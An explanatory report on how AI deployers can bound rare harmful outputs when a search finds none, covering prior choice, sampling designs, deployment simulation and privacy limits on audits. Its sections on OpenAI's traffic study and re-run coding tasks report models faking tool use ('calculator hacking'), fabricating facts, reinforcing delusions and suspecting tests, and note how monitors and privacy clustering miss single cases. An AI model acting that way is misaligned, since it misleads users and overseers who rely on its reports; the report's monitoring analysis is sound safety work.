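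A veterinary claim that a population is free of a disease can allow for some infected animals. Johnson, Su and colleagues (2004), for example, call a population "disease-free" when the prevalence is below a threshold. *Scientific report on the analysis of the 2‐year compulsory intensified monitoring*, which covers scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep and goats, points out that if a survey designed to detect a prevalence of 10% finds no cases, up to 10% of the animals could still be infected. According to *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia*, a 2013 regulation replaced EU member states' status as free of classical scrapie with "negligible risk", because freedom from such a disease is so hard to demonstrate.

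Vets can justify a threshold above zero because a contagious disease that has been in a country for some time is unlikely to be in only one animal. Even so, the threshold is partly a judgement. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, a study of polio in Nigeria, set its threshold without firm evidence of how low prevalence could fall while the virus kept spreading. It used a low threshold because declaring polio eliminated too early would have serious consequences, and tested two less strict ones to see how much the choice mattered.

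Bad advice doesn't spread from one conversation to the next, so there could easily be just one other case. The method suits software bugs better. A deployer could reasonably choose a design prevalence well above zero for something like the routing bug, which affected about 0.8% of one model's requests from the start. But any threshold that a sample could test would be far too high for an output that the model produces at random once in 50 million conversations.

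### Combining several sources

Vets also get evidence from slaughterhouses, farmers' reports and routine tests, none of which is a random sample. *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (Martin, Cameron and Greiner, 2007) shows how to combine such sources using scenario trees. A tree divides the population into groups with different risks, then sets out the steps that lead to a case in each group being found or missed. This is used to calculate the probability that each source would find the infection if it were present at the design prevalence. If the sources are independent, the chance that they all miss it is the product of their individual chances of missing it.

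A deployer could treat its users' complaints as a second source. Suppose the design prevalence is one per million, which means 100 other cases, each with a different user. The search of 1 million conversations has a 55% chance of finding at least one. If each affected user has a 0.5% chance of making a complaint that the deployer would recognise, the chance of at least one such complaint is 39%. Together, the two sources have about a 73% chance of producing at least one case. A lack of complaints can therefore be evidence, provided the deployer has some basis for the 0.5%.

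The 73% is too high if the monitor and the users overlook the same subtle advice. Sergeant's correction for surveys that test the same herds twice lowers a herd's probability of infection after a clean first result, before counting the second survey. This keeps the second survey from counting fully for herds that already looked healthy, but it doesn't help with a kind of case that neither survey can detect.

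*Combining information from surveys of several species* used scenario trees to estimate the probability that Sweden, Finland and mainland Norway were free of a parasitic tapeworm. The researchers combined data from up to five animal populations over ten years and set a separate design prevalence (the infection rate a survey is designed to detect) for each. A deployer with a phone app, a website and business customers would similarly need a separate threshold failure rate for each product, since there is no reason to expect them all to fail at the same rate.

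In a scenario tree, a search also counts for more if it targets the conversations where cases are most likely. Suppose a tenth of all conversations are about medicines, and the bad advice is 20 times as common in those as in the rest. If the overall prevalence is one per million, it is about 6.9 per million among conversations about medicines. A random sample of a million of those has a more than 99% chance of containing at least one detectable case, compared with 55% for a million conversations of all kinds. But if the advice is no more common in conversations about medicines, the chance is about 55% there too, and the deployer will have overestimated how likely its search was to find a case.

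The result applies only to the places searched, however good the search was. *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants* reports calculations for a viral disease of sheep and goats in Georgia and Armenia. The researchers left out districts they had not sampled and said that their results applied only to the areas sampled. Similarly, a deployer's limit of 375 does not cover unrecorded conversations.

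Clean results from earlier months also count, but only up to a point, because each new model version may introduce a new failure. Suppose every monthly release has a 5% chance of introducing a failure at or above the design prevalence, and every monthly search has a 55% chance of finding such a failure if one exists. Each clean search raises the probability that no such failure exists, but each release lowers it. By Sergeant's formula, this probability levels off at about 96%. A deployer that starts at 80% gets within a percentage point of that limit after four clean months.

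### The dispute over priors

Unlike the rule of three, a Bayesian analysis can use what the deployer knew before the search. The deployer starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible prevalence, and updates it with the search results to get a posterior. From the posterior, the deployer can calculate quantities that the rule of three doesn't provide, such as the probability that there are fewer than ten cases outside the sample. But when the sample contains no cases, these quantities depend heavily on the prior.

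Some priors are supposed to be neutral. The uniform prior treats every prevalence from 0 to 100% as equally likely and gives almost the same upper limit as the rule of three, 375 conversations in the running example. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, puts more weight near 0 and 100% and gives a limit of about 240. Priors with even more weight at the extremes can bring the limit as close to zero as you like. These differences hardly matter when a sample contains many cases, but when it contains none, Winkler and colleagues think it is misleading to call any of the priors neutral.

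They recommend basing the prior on what is already known. For the new contrast agent, they chose a prior with an average risk equal to the old agent's and a 95% chance that the new agent was less than five times as risky. After 167 patients without a reaction, the upper limit on the risk was 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three. They point out that the uniform prior gives a 50% chance, before any data, that more than half of all patients will have a serious reaction, which no doctor would believe.

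Their other example shows that a cautious limit can make a real illness seem less likely. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for certain metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The probability that she was ill depended on how often the test gave false positives. The rule of three put that rate at no more than 3/13,000, and using this limit gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. With a prior based on expert advice, the chance was 5.3%. A deployer that likewise assumed a high false-alarm rate for its monitor would be too quick to dismiss the next flag.

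Other statisticians defend the uniform prior. Tuyl and colleagues prefer it to the alternatives and found that it was one of only two common neutral priors to agree with the rule of three. Tuyl (2017) argues in *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model* that a rival "objective" prior breaks down when some counts are zero. The disagreement is mainly about which prior to use. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, found no acceptable way to handle a count of zero without Bayesian methods.

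Seeing no reactions in 167 patients almost completely rules out a risk above 50%, so Winkler and colleagues' objection to the uniform prior is weaker than it looks. The choice of prior matters mainly because of how it distributes probability among very low risks, where there is little evidence. Their own prior is equivalent to having seen 0.042 reactions in 28 patients. Although that is very little data, the prior lowers the limit about sixteenfold, largely because it puts most of the probability very close to zero. A radiologist with no stake in the new agent might reasonably choose such a prior. But a deployer has an interest in a low number, so its readers have good reason to prefer the rule of three, which they can check without trusting the deployer's judgement.

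The choice of prior matters even more for the claim that there were no other cases at all. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) recounts an old objection to the uniform prior, which is that the probability that every future case will be clean stays at zero however many clean cases you observe. The statistician Harold Jeffreys therefore suggested reserving some prior probability for the extremes, including exactly zero cases, as *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) explains.

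Three deployers could search the same 1 million conversations with the same monitor, find nothing, and reach completely different conclusions:

- One starts by treating every number of other cases from zero to 100 million as equally likely. Its probability of no other cases is 0.8%.
- One gives zero cases a 50% chance and spreads the rest evenly over every number from one to 100 million. Its probability is above 99.999%, because the search rules out nearly all of those numbers.
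- One gives zero cases a 50% chance and exactly one other case a 50% chance. Its probability is 50.2%.

The third deployer's prior is probably the most realistic for a rare, random output, and that deployer has learned almost nothing from its search. The second deployer's 99.999% comes from assuming that if there were any other cases, there would almost certainly be millions.

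## How the sample is drawn, with a test on ChatGPT traffic

A limit such as 375 conversations holds only if the deployer draws its sample at random from all the traffic its claim covers. Real samples usually leave some traffic out, and a deployer may prefer to read the conversations that look riskiest. Both affect what the deployer can conclude from finding no harm.

The most explicit published test of absence on chatbot traffic is of H3, the OpenAI hypothesis from the first section that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or higher. Williams and colleagues preregistered it on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking, and didn't look at the results until 21 April.

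The sample was about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 from 12 to 26 March. An automated audit searched them for misaligned behaviour outside the 20 categories the researchers already tracked, such as lying about tools or encouraging emotional dependence. If the audit had proposed a new category, the researchers would have checked it against a preregistered rubric and counted how often it occurred. The audit found none, which is consistent with H3.

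### Where the limit comes from

The researchers assumed that the audit would notice any new type that appeared at least ten times in the sample, and that there were at most ten new types. They accepted a 5% chance of missing at least one type at or above the limit. Dividing the 5% equally allows a 0.5% chance of missing each type, which keeps the chance of missing any of the ten at or below 5%.

The limit is therefore the lowest prevalence *θ* for which

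Pr[Binomial(700,000, *θ*) < 10] ≤ 0.05/10.

A type that occurs ten times on average in samples of this size isn't common enough to reliably appear at least ten times, because 46% of samples would contain fewer. That chance falls to 7% with an average of 15 occurrences and 0.5% with an average of 20. Twenty occurrences in 700,000 is 2.86 per 100,000, or about 0.003%.

The rule of three would give a much lower limit of 0.43 per 100,000, but only for a single type that the audit recognised the first time it appeared. Allowing for ten types raises the limit to 0.76, and also requiring ten occurrences for recognition raises it to 2.86. Allowing for 100 types instead of ten would raise it only slightly further, to about 3.4.

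Suppose GPT-5.4 had produced a billion turns (single answers) in those two weeks. A new behaviour just below the limit would have occurred about 28,600 times, and H3 would still be true. H3 limits each type of behaviour separately, so it would also be true if ten such behaviours had occurred about 286,000 times in total.

H3 doesn't cover kinds of misbehaviour OpenAI already knew about. In the GPT-5.4 traffic, graders labelled about 322 turns per 100,000 as fabricated facts, meaning the model presented something as true although its reasoning indicated otherwise. They labelled 5.2 per 100,000 as mirroring or reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, which would be 52,000 in a billion turns.

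### The audit's recall

The only evidence that the audit can recognise a new type comes from "calculator hacking", which began with GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues later found that their audit would have discovered this before release, but they acknowledge that the evidence is limited to "one relatively prevalent behavior". At the rate they measured for GPT-5.4, 35.2 per 100,000, calculator hacking would appear about 250 times in a sample of 700,000. An audit could find a behaviour that common and still easily overlook one that appears ten times.

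Suppose recall is really 50%. This could mean that the audit detects each occurrence half the time. If it identifies a type after detecting ten occurrences, the sample then has to contain about 40 on average instead of 20, and the limit doubles to 5.7 per 100,000, or about 57,000 in a billion turns. But if the audit can't detect half of all types at all, no limit holds with 95% confidence, for the same reason as with a monitor that can't detect certain phrasings of the bad advice.

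The result also depends on the rubric, which determines which behaviours count as new. OpenAI tracks calculator hacking separately, but a reviewer who had never heard of it might have filed it under "lying about tools". So an audit can miss a new behaviour even if it flags every example of it.

### The traffic that H3 covers

The calculation treats each sampled conversation as an independent draw. Uniform random selection makes this reasonable even if failures are concentrated on a few users, but the result applies only to the two weeks sampled. H3 left out the first week after release, when an early fault might have appeared and disappeared. The result is also weak evidence about later months, because for the typical category in the study, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions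 to the model) may explain some of this variation.

The study excluded Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It also excluded conversations with file attachments, for technical reasons, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Privacy rules make some of this traffic unavailable, as the next section explains. The sample would leave out someone who photographed a prescription label and asked ChatGPT whether to stop taking the medicine, and anyone using another company's chatbot built on the API. If the included traffic made up 60% of a billion turns, a new behaviour could have occurred up to about 17,000 times in that traffic without reaching the limit. H3 would put no limit on how often it occurred in the other 400 million turns.

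The null result therefore supports only the claim that, from 12 to 26 March, no new type of misaligned behaviour reached 2.86 per 100,000 turns in the traffic the study covered, provided that the audit would have noticed any type that appeared ten times. This is more useful than most claims of absence, because readers can check the arithmetic and replace any assumption they doubt. But it wouldn't help the deployer in the running example, who needs to know about individual cases rather than rates. Wrong medical advice may also be an honest mistake, which might not count as misaligned behaviour.

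### Uniform, stratified and triggered samples

A uniform sample gives every eligible conversation the same chance of selection, so it can turn up failures that nobody expected, but nearly all the conversations reviewed will be harmless. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that its uniform samples can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has about a 10% chance of including an example.

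In a stratified sample, the deployer divides the conversations into groups and searches a larger share of the riskier groups. Suppose 10 million of its 100 million conversations are about medicines, and it can search only 1 million in total. A uniform sample would include about 100,000 conversations about medicines. The deployer could instead search 500,000 conversations about medicines and 500,000 of the other 90 million.

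If the bad advice can occur only in conversations about medicines, finding nothing with 80% recall now gives a limit of 75 conversations instead of 375. But if it can also occur elsewhere, perhaps when someone asks about a diet and mentions a prescription in passing, the limit rises to 675, because the deployer has searched a smaller share of the other conversations. As with a scenario tree, the gain depends on the deployer being right about where the failures occur.

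Staff can also search for cases similar to a known one. After the hospital case, they might look for conversations that mention the same medicine or contain similar advice. This is often the quickest way to find more victims, and it worked for Okta, which found the intruder's overlooked downloads by searching for an IP address that a customer had provided. But even if such a search finds nothing, there may still be cases that don't resemble the first one.

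OpenAI's Challenging Prompts test set is built from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. GPT-5.4 produced no disallowed extremist content on this test, and neither did the three models before it. But in real traffic, the rate of such content rose from 0.8 per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4, according to Williams and colleagues. (The 0.8 represents only about two cases, so the size of the increase is uncertain.) Over three releases, the real rate for a category covered by the test changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 instances. Challenging Prompts predicted the direction of the change in seven of them, which is about what chance would produce.

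A high failure rate on known cases is just as hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model makes factual errors in conversations that users had flagged for such errors, and warns against reading the results as rates for ordinary traffic.

### Importance sampling

With importance sampling, a deployer can concentrate on risky conversations and still estimate the number of failures in all of them. Every conversation has some chance of selection, but the risky ones have a higher chance, and each failure found there counts for less. Suppose the deployer makes *m* draws, and the conversation it gets on draw *i* had a probability *p*ᵢ of being the one drawn. Let *y*ᵢ be 1 if that conversation contains a failure and 0 if it doesn't. The estimated number of failures is

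(1/*m*) Σ *y*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ.

In the running example, suppose the deployer is nine times as likely to draw each of the 10 million conversations about medicines as each of the other 90 million. Each draw then has a one in 20 million chance of picking a given conversation about medicines and a one in 180 million chance of picking any other given conversation. With 1 million draws, each failure found in a conversation about medicines counts as 20 failures, and each one found elsewhere counts as 180. If the deployer finds six failures in conversations about medicines and one elsewhere, the estimate is 6 × 20 + 1 × 180 = 300, assuming perfect recall. Without the weights, the estimate would be 700, because seven failures in 1 million draws would be scaled up to 100 million conversations.

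The single failure in the second group accounts for more than half of the estimate. By chance, the deployer could easily have found none there, which would make the estimate 120, or two, which would make it 480.

If the deployer finds no failures, it has nothing to reweight, so the estimate is zero whatever probabilities it chose. The upper limit then depends on the conversations least likely to be drawn. Here the limit is 675 with 80% recall, the same as for the stratified sample. Importance sampling is a good way to measure a rare failure that the search finds, but it can't prove that failures are absent when the search finds none.

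*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks a policy. The system selects images and videos with probability proportional to their number of views multiplied by a risk score from a safety model, and a language model labels the selected items. In three policy areas, the share of sampled items that broke policy was 6 to 11 times as high as when Pinterest sampled by views alone.

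The risk score affects only which items the system selects, so a poor score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. In a simulation that made the score much worse at identifying violations, the confidence interval widened by 63%, but the estimate stayed accurate on average. Relying too heavily on the score widens the interval more. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval nearly three times as wide as using the score itself, because the estimate then depended on a few items with very large weights.

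Dobi and colleagues also found that prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, which is another reason not to rely on an absence of complaints. Their system measures views, though, and they leave measuring the share of users who saw at least one violation to future work.

### Rare answers to a single prompt

Importance sampling can also estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to one particular prompt. If the probability is one in 10,000, a researcher would have to ask the question tens of thousands of times to measure it well. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, instead create an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activations, which makes harmful answers much more common. They collect *k* answers from that version and estimate the original model's probability of harm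 as

(1/*k*) Σ *h*(*x*ᵢ) *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ).

Here *h*(*x*ᵢ) is 1 if answer *x*ᵢ is harmful and 0 otherwise, *p*(*x*ᵢ) is the probability that the original model gives that answer, and *q*(*x*ᵢ) is the probability that the unsafe version does. If half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and each of those is 10,000 times as likely as under the original, the estimate is 0.5/10,000, or one in 20,000. In tests, this method matched ordinary repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

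Sampling only one answer per request can make a model look much safer than it is. When the researchers sampled one answer to each of 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%.

The chance of a harmful answer also depends on how a question is worded. The same model had about a one in 8 million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but the chance was 28% for one of 25 ordinary rewordings. Testing only the exact prompt from a complaint would miss such differences.

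The method requires access to the model's weights, so a deployer that rents a model through an API can't use it. The experiments also covered only small models without extended reasoning, and most of the prompts were harmful requests. The researchers chose harmless questions that were likely to elicit flattery or made-up claims, because an ordinary question has a negligible chance of doing so. The medicine question in the running example was probably closer to an ordinary one.

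Angell and colleagues build on an earlier forecasting method by Jones and colleagues to get from individual prompts to a whole deployment. The method ranks test prompts by elicitation probability and measures how quickly the probability rises towards the top of the ranking. With 1,000 test prompts, for example, the researchers can compare the riskiest 1% with the riskiest 0.1%. They convert the probabilities to a scale on which the trend is roughly a straight line, fit a line to the ten highest values, and extend it to predict the probability for the riskiest prompt among 100,000. These predictions were too low about a third of the time.

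For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues measured only the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because estimating the chance of any harmful answer took too much computation. Angell and colleagues' estimates need less computation, which largely removes that problem. However, they tested their forecasts by using 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the other 70%. This is a fairly easy test, since the second group was only about twice the size of the first and consisted mostly of rewordings of the same requests. Both methods also assume that future prompts will resemble the test prompts, so the forecast may not apply to a new group of users who ask different questions.

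### Re-running old conversations

The H3 test used answers that users had received. Most of the study by Williams and colleagues instead examines deployment simulation, a way to forecast how a new model will behave. Researchers take real conversations with an older model, replace the last answer with one from the new model, and count how often the new model misbehaves.

Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes, compared with seven for Challenging Prompts. According to OpenAI, the simulation's rate estimates were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. But a preregistered comparison found no evidence that the GPT-5.4 forecasts were more accurate overall than assuming every rate would stay at its GPT-5.2 level.

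The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A team with only the simulation would have placed this behaviour below H3's limit of 2.86.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers re-ran GPT-5.4's conversations with GPT-5.4. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the live product, probably because the two used different software to generate answers. OpenAI has since improved the simulation, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median error of 1.2 when re-running GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5. But the changes were so large that the company couldn't fairly check its earlier GPT-5.5 forecasts against real traffic.

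Even a perfect simulation would measure only a propensity, which is how often a model tends to misbehave in a given situation. OpenAI compared the "relative propensities" of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol by re-running 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both models. A monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. It flagged neither at the highest severity, which covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, each model could still take such actions in up to about 5.5 of every 100,000 tasks, even if the monitor never missed one. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning also showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the re-run tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models, so GPT-6 Astra may have behaved better than it would in real use.

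A re-run can't show what a particular user was told, because it generates new answers. Suppose 1,000 other people asked the chatbot whether to stop the same medicine, and the deployer kept their questions but deleted the answers. It puts each question to the same model ten times and gets bad advice in three of the 10,000 new answers, a propensity of 0.03%. The expected number of these users who received the bad advice is 0.3, and the chance that at least one did is about 26%. That might be reason enough to warn all 1,000, but it doesn't identify anyone who received the advice, because the original answer to any of the questions could have been good or bad, whatever the ten new answers were.

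If the deployer still has the original answers, it can read them to see what the chatbot told each user, but not whether anyone was harmed.

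## What privacy protection removes from view

Some deployers may no longer have the original answers because they promised to delete them. Under other privacy rules, deployers keep the records but stop staff from reading them, hide which conversations came from the same person, or limit what they publish. Deployers choose these rules, so they can work out in advance what a search will miss, which they can't do with a logging fault.

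### Deletion and zero data retention

Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* covers its consumer plans, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* covers its API and business products. OpenAI publishes similar rules for its own API. These were the main terms in late 2026:

| Record | How long the company keeps it |
|---|---|
| Claude conversation that the user deletes | Up to 30 days after deletion |
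| Claude consumer conversation, if the user allows training | Up to 5 years, de-identified |
| Prompts and outputs in Anthropic's API | Up to 30 days |
| Claude conversation flagged for breaking the usage policy | Up to 2 years, and its classifier scores up to 7 years |
| Feedback on Claude, such as a thumbs down | 5 years |
| OpenAI API logs for detecting abuse, which may include prompts and responses | Up to 30 days, or longer if the law or the prevention of harm requires it |

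Suppose the chatbot in the running example began giving bad advice 90 days ago, and the deployer deletes each record after 30 days. If use was steady, only a third of the exposures still have a record. A search with 80% recall would find a given case about 27% of the time, so finding nothing would lower the probability of another case only from 20% to about 15.5%. People who go into hospital or hire a lawyer may well take longer than 30 days to complain, and by then their records would be gone.

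Keeping flagged conversations for longer helps only if the monitor detected the failure at the time. After the first month, most of what remains in an API log is what an older monitor flagged. If that monitor couldn't detect bad medical advice, a much better one won't find the advice in the surviving records.

Some business customers have a zero data retention contract, under which the AI company doesn't store their prompts and responses once it has answered. Anthropic can still keep data to comply with the law or combat misuse, for example, and OpenAI still keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material.

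Under such a contract, the deployer may still keep its own log. A clinic that runs a chatbot on Claude, for example, might log its patients' conversations. But the clinic can search only those conversations, and Anthropic can't search them at all, so neither could tell whether the same failure had affected patients at other clinics.

From 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required data from its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to be kept for 30 days, whatever the customer's contract said. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 as a result, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. On 1 September, Anthropic announced a compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the records in their own cloud storage. It reached public beta in November, as Pogorelec reports in *Anthropic wants to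 catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

On 19 August 2026, OpenAI promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* to keep offering zero data retention for its most capable models. However, its API terms let it withdraw the option from particular customers for particular models after written notice.

### Records that staff can't read or connect

Logs usually still include records of users who opt out of training, but researchers may have to exclude them, as OpenAI did in its test of ChatGPT traffic. People with something private to discuss have more reason to opt out. Suppose 20% of users opt out, but they account for 40% of the conversations about medicines. A study of the remaining users would cover 80% of users but only 60% of the conversations where bad advice about medicines could have occurred.

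Limits on staff access preserve the record but make it slower to check. By default, Anthropic lets no employee read retained conversations with the models under its June rule. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags it. Similar controls slowed the company's engineers as they looked for the three bugs of 2025.

De-identification removes names and account identifiers, and if it also removes the link between one person's conversations, the deployer can no longer count users. Ten records of the same bad advice might come from ten people or from one, and the deployer can't warn any of them. The deployer may also miss harm that develops over several conversations. A user might ask on Monday whether to stop a medicine and on Thursday why they feel faint. Together the two conversations suggest an injury, but a reviewer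 who sees them separately has little reason to connect them.

### How Clio hides a single case

A deployer can also use software to summarize patterns in the conversations and show staff only the summary. Anthropic does this with a system called Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe in *Clio* (2024).

1. A language model extracts "facets" from each conversation, such as its language or topic, and leaves out private details. A question about stopping a particular tablet might become "asks about managing blood pressure medicine".
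2. Software converts each topic into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An algorithm called k-means then groups conversations whose numbers are close together.
3. Clio discards any group, or cluster, that has too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads sample conversations from each remaining cluster and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
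5. A model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still reveals private information.
6. Clio arranges the clusters from broad to narrow, and analysts browse them on a map.

Clio is cheap enough to run on heavy traffic. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so 100 million would cost about $49,000 at the same rate. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the true mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

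A single case of bad advice can disappear from Clio's output if its topic is unusual enough to form a separate cluster, because Clio discards clusters that are too small. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from systems like Clio, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum size. With that minimum, analysts would see the same output whether the advice had appeared in 49 conversations or none.

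The conversation more likely joins a large cluster of ordinary questions about blood pressure medicine, because the user's question was ordinary and only the answer was wrong. If the cluster has 40,000 conversations and the model reads 50 of them before writing its summary, the chance that it reads the bad one is about one in 800. Even if it does, the summary would probably leave it out, because the summary describes what the conversations have in common.

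Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't prove the absence of a behaviour and isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. They recommend using it alongside other methods, such as surveys of users.

When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its policies, it drops the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results back to accounts. These runs can find misuse that reading one conversation at a time would miss. In one run, many accounts were generating search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were part of a coordinated spam operation. Clio also helped to find weaknesses in Anthropic's monitors, which had flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unconstrained roleplay on sensitive themes. But the enforcement runs still exclude some customers with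 zero-retention contracts, and because they look for patterns across conversations, they could also miss a single bad answer to an ordinary question.

### What differential privacy rules out

Clio's privacy depends on the models leaving out private details. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final clusters, but a sample can't rule out private information elsewhere. Google's Urania (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) provides a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. It adds random noise to the clustering and to the keyword counts in each cluster, then releases only the keywords that remain common and generates the summaries from them.

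Google has since applied Urania to people's requests for AI-generated images. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) reports that evaluators in earlier tests preferred Urania's summaries to ones made without the privacy guarantee. For common uses, strong privacy may therefore reduce the quality of summaries very little.

Privacy protection hides a single case almost completely. *SHIP* (2026), which introduces a newer privacy-protecting system, describes a standard step called private partition selection, which keeps only categories with enough support. One version adds noise to the number of users in each category and releases the category only if the noisy number passes a threshold. With a typical form of noise and a threshold of 14.1 users, a category with 20 users appears about 99.9% of the time, while a category with one user appears about one time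 in a million.

The definition of differential privacy shows that no cleverer design can avoid the problem. Let *M* be the randomised procedure that turns the records into a published report. Let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of records that differ only in one user's data. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible reports,

Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

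Changing one person's data can't make any kind of report much more likely. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for the guarantee to fail, often far below one in a million.

Now let *D* be the records if no other user received the bad advice, and *D*′ the same records except that one other user did. Someone reading the report wants a test that tells these apart, which means choosing a set *S* of reports that will count as a sign of another case. The test's false-alarm rate, *α*, is Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*]. Its power, the chance that it detects the other case, is Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]. Putting these into the definition gives

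power ≤ exp(ε) × *α* + δ.

With ε at 1, a false-alarm rate of 5% and a negligible δ, the power is at most 2.718 × 5%, or about 14%. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) credits this bound, for δ = 0, to Wasserman and Zhou (2010). It adds that the power reaches the maximum only if a report uses its whole privacy allowance to reveal one person's information. The power would be much lower for a general summary of chatbot use.

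Even at maximum power, a negative result would lower the deployer's probability of another case only from 20% to about 18.5%. The limit on power loosens quickly as the number of affected users grows, because the guarantee for a group of *k* users replaces ε with *k*ε. For two affected users the power can be as high as 37%, and for three the formula no longer gives a useful limit. A private report can therefore measure a failure that affected thousands of people quite accurately, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a single person was affected.

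Differential privacy limits what a deployer publishes, but the deployer can still search its own raw records for the bad advice. If it then announces, based on an exact count, that no one else was affected, the announcement isn't differentially private, because one user's data could make it false. The loss of privacy is small, since the announcement names nobody, but a deployer has to accept it to make the claim honestly.

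### The 20 million ChatGPT logs

In a copyright case against OpenAI, a court had to decide whether outsiders could search users' conversations. The New York Times and other publishers wanted to know whether ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats*, the logs were also relevant to OpenAI's claim that the Times had manipulated evidence. Unlike the publishers' own prompts, a random sample could show what ChatGPT gave ordinary users.

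The publishers asked for 120 million logs, and OpenAI negotiated the number down to 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that this random sample covered December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded the API and the Enterprise, Edu and Business products. On 7 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the logs in de-identified form.

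OpenAI objected that disclosing the 20 million ChatGPT logs would ignore longstanding privacy standards, and it disputed their relevance. It offered to search the logs itself and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers. On 2 December, Wang refused to reconsider. She held that OpenAI hadn't shown how users' privacy was at risk, since the logs were de-identified and a protective order restricted their use, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* notes that OpenAI's offer to run the search did not persuade the court.

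OpenAI's offer would have exposed far fewer conversations. But the publishers would have had to trust OpenAI's search, because they would have had no unselected logs to check for cases it had missed.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

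Сизов reports further allegations in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian site InternetUA. An OpenAI engineer allegedly testified that before the lawsuit the company already had about 78 million de-identified conversations, which it used to study possible infringement. The sample of 20 million it delivered in December allegedly contained so many redactions that the court called it unusable. If these allegations are right, OpenAI's privacy objection was weaker than it appeared, because the company had already done much of the work it described as a burden. Rijo reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) that at the start of November 2026 the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, a decision without a full trial.

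One clear example in a sample of 20 million conversations would prove that ChatGPT reproduced an article, but finding none wouldn't prove that it never did. If the publishers read every log perfectly and found no copied text, the rule of three would still give a 95% upper limit of 150 conversations with copied text per billion of the kind sampled. Heavy redaction would raise that limit by hiding some of the copied text.

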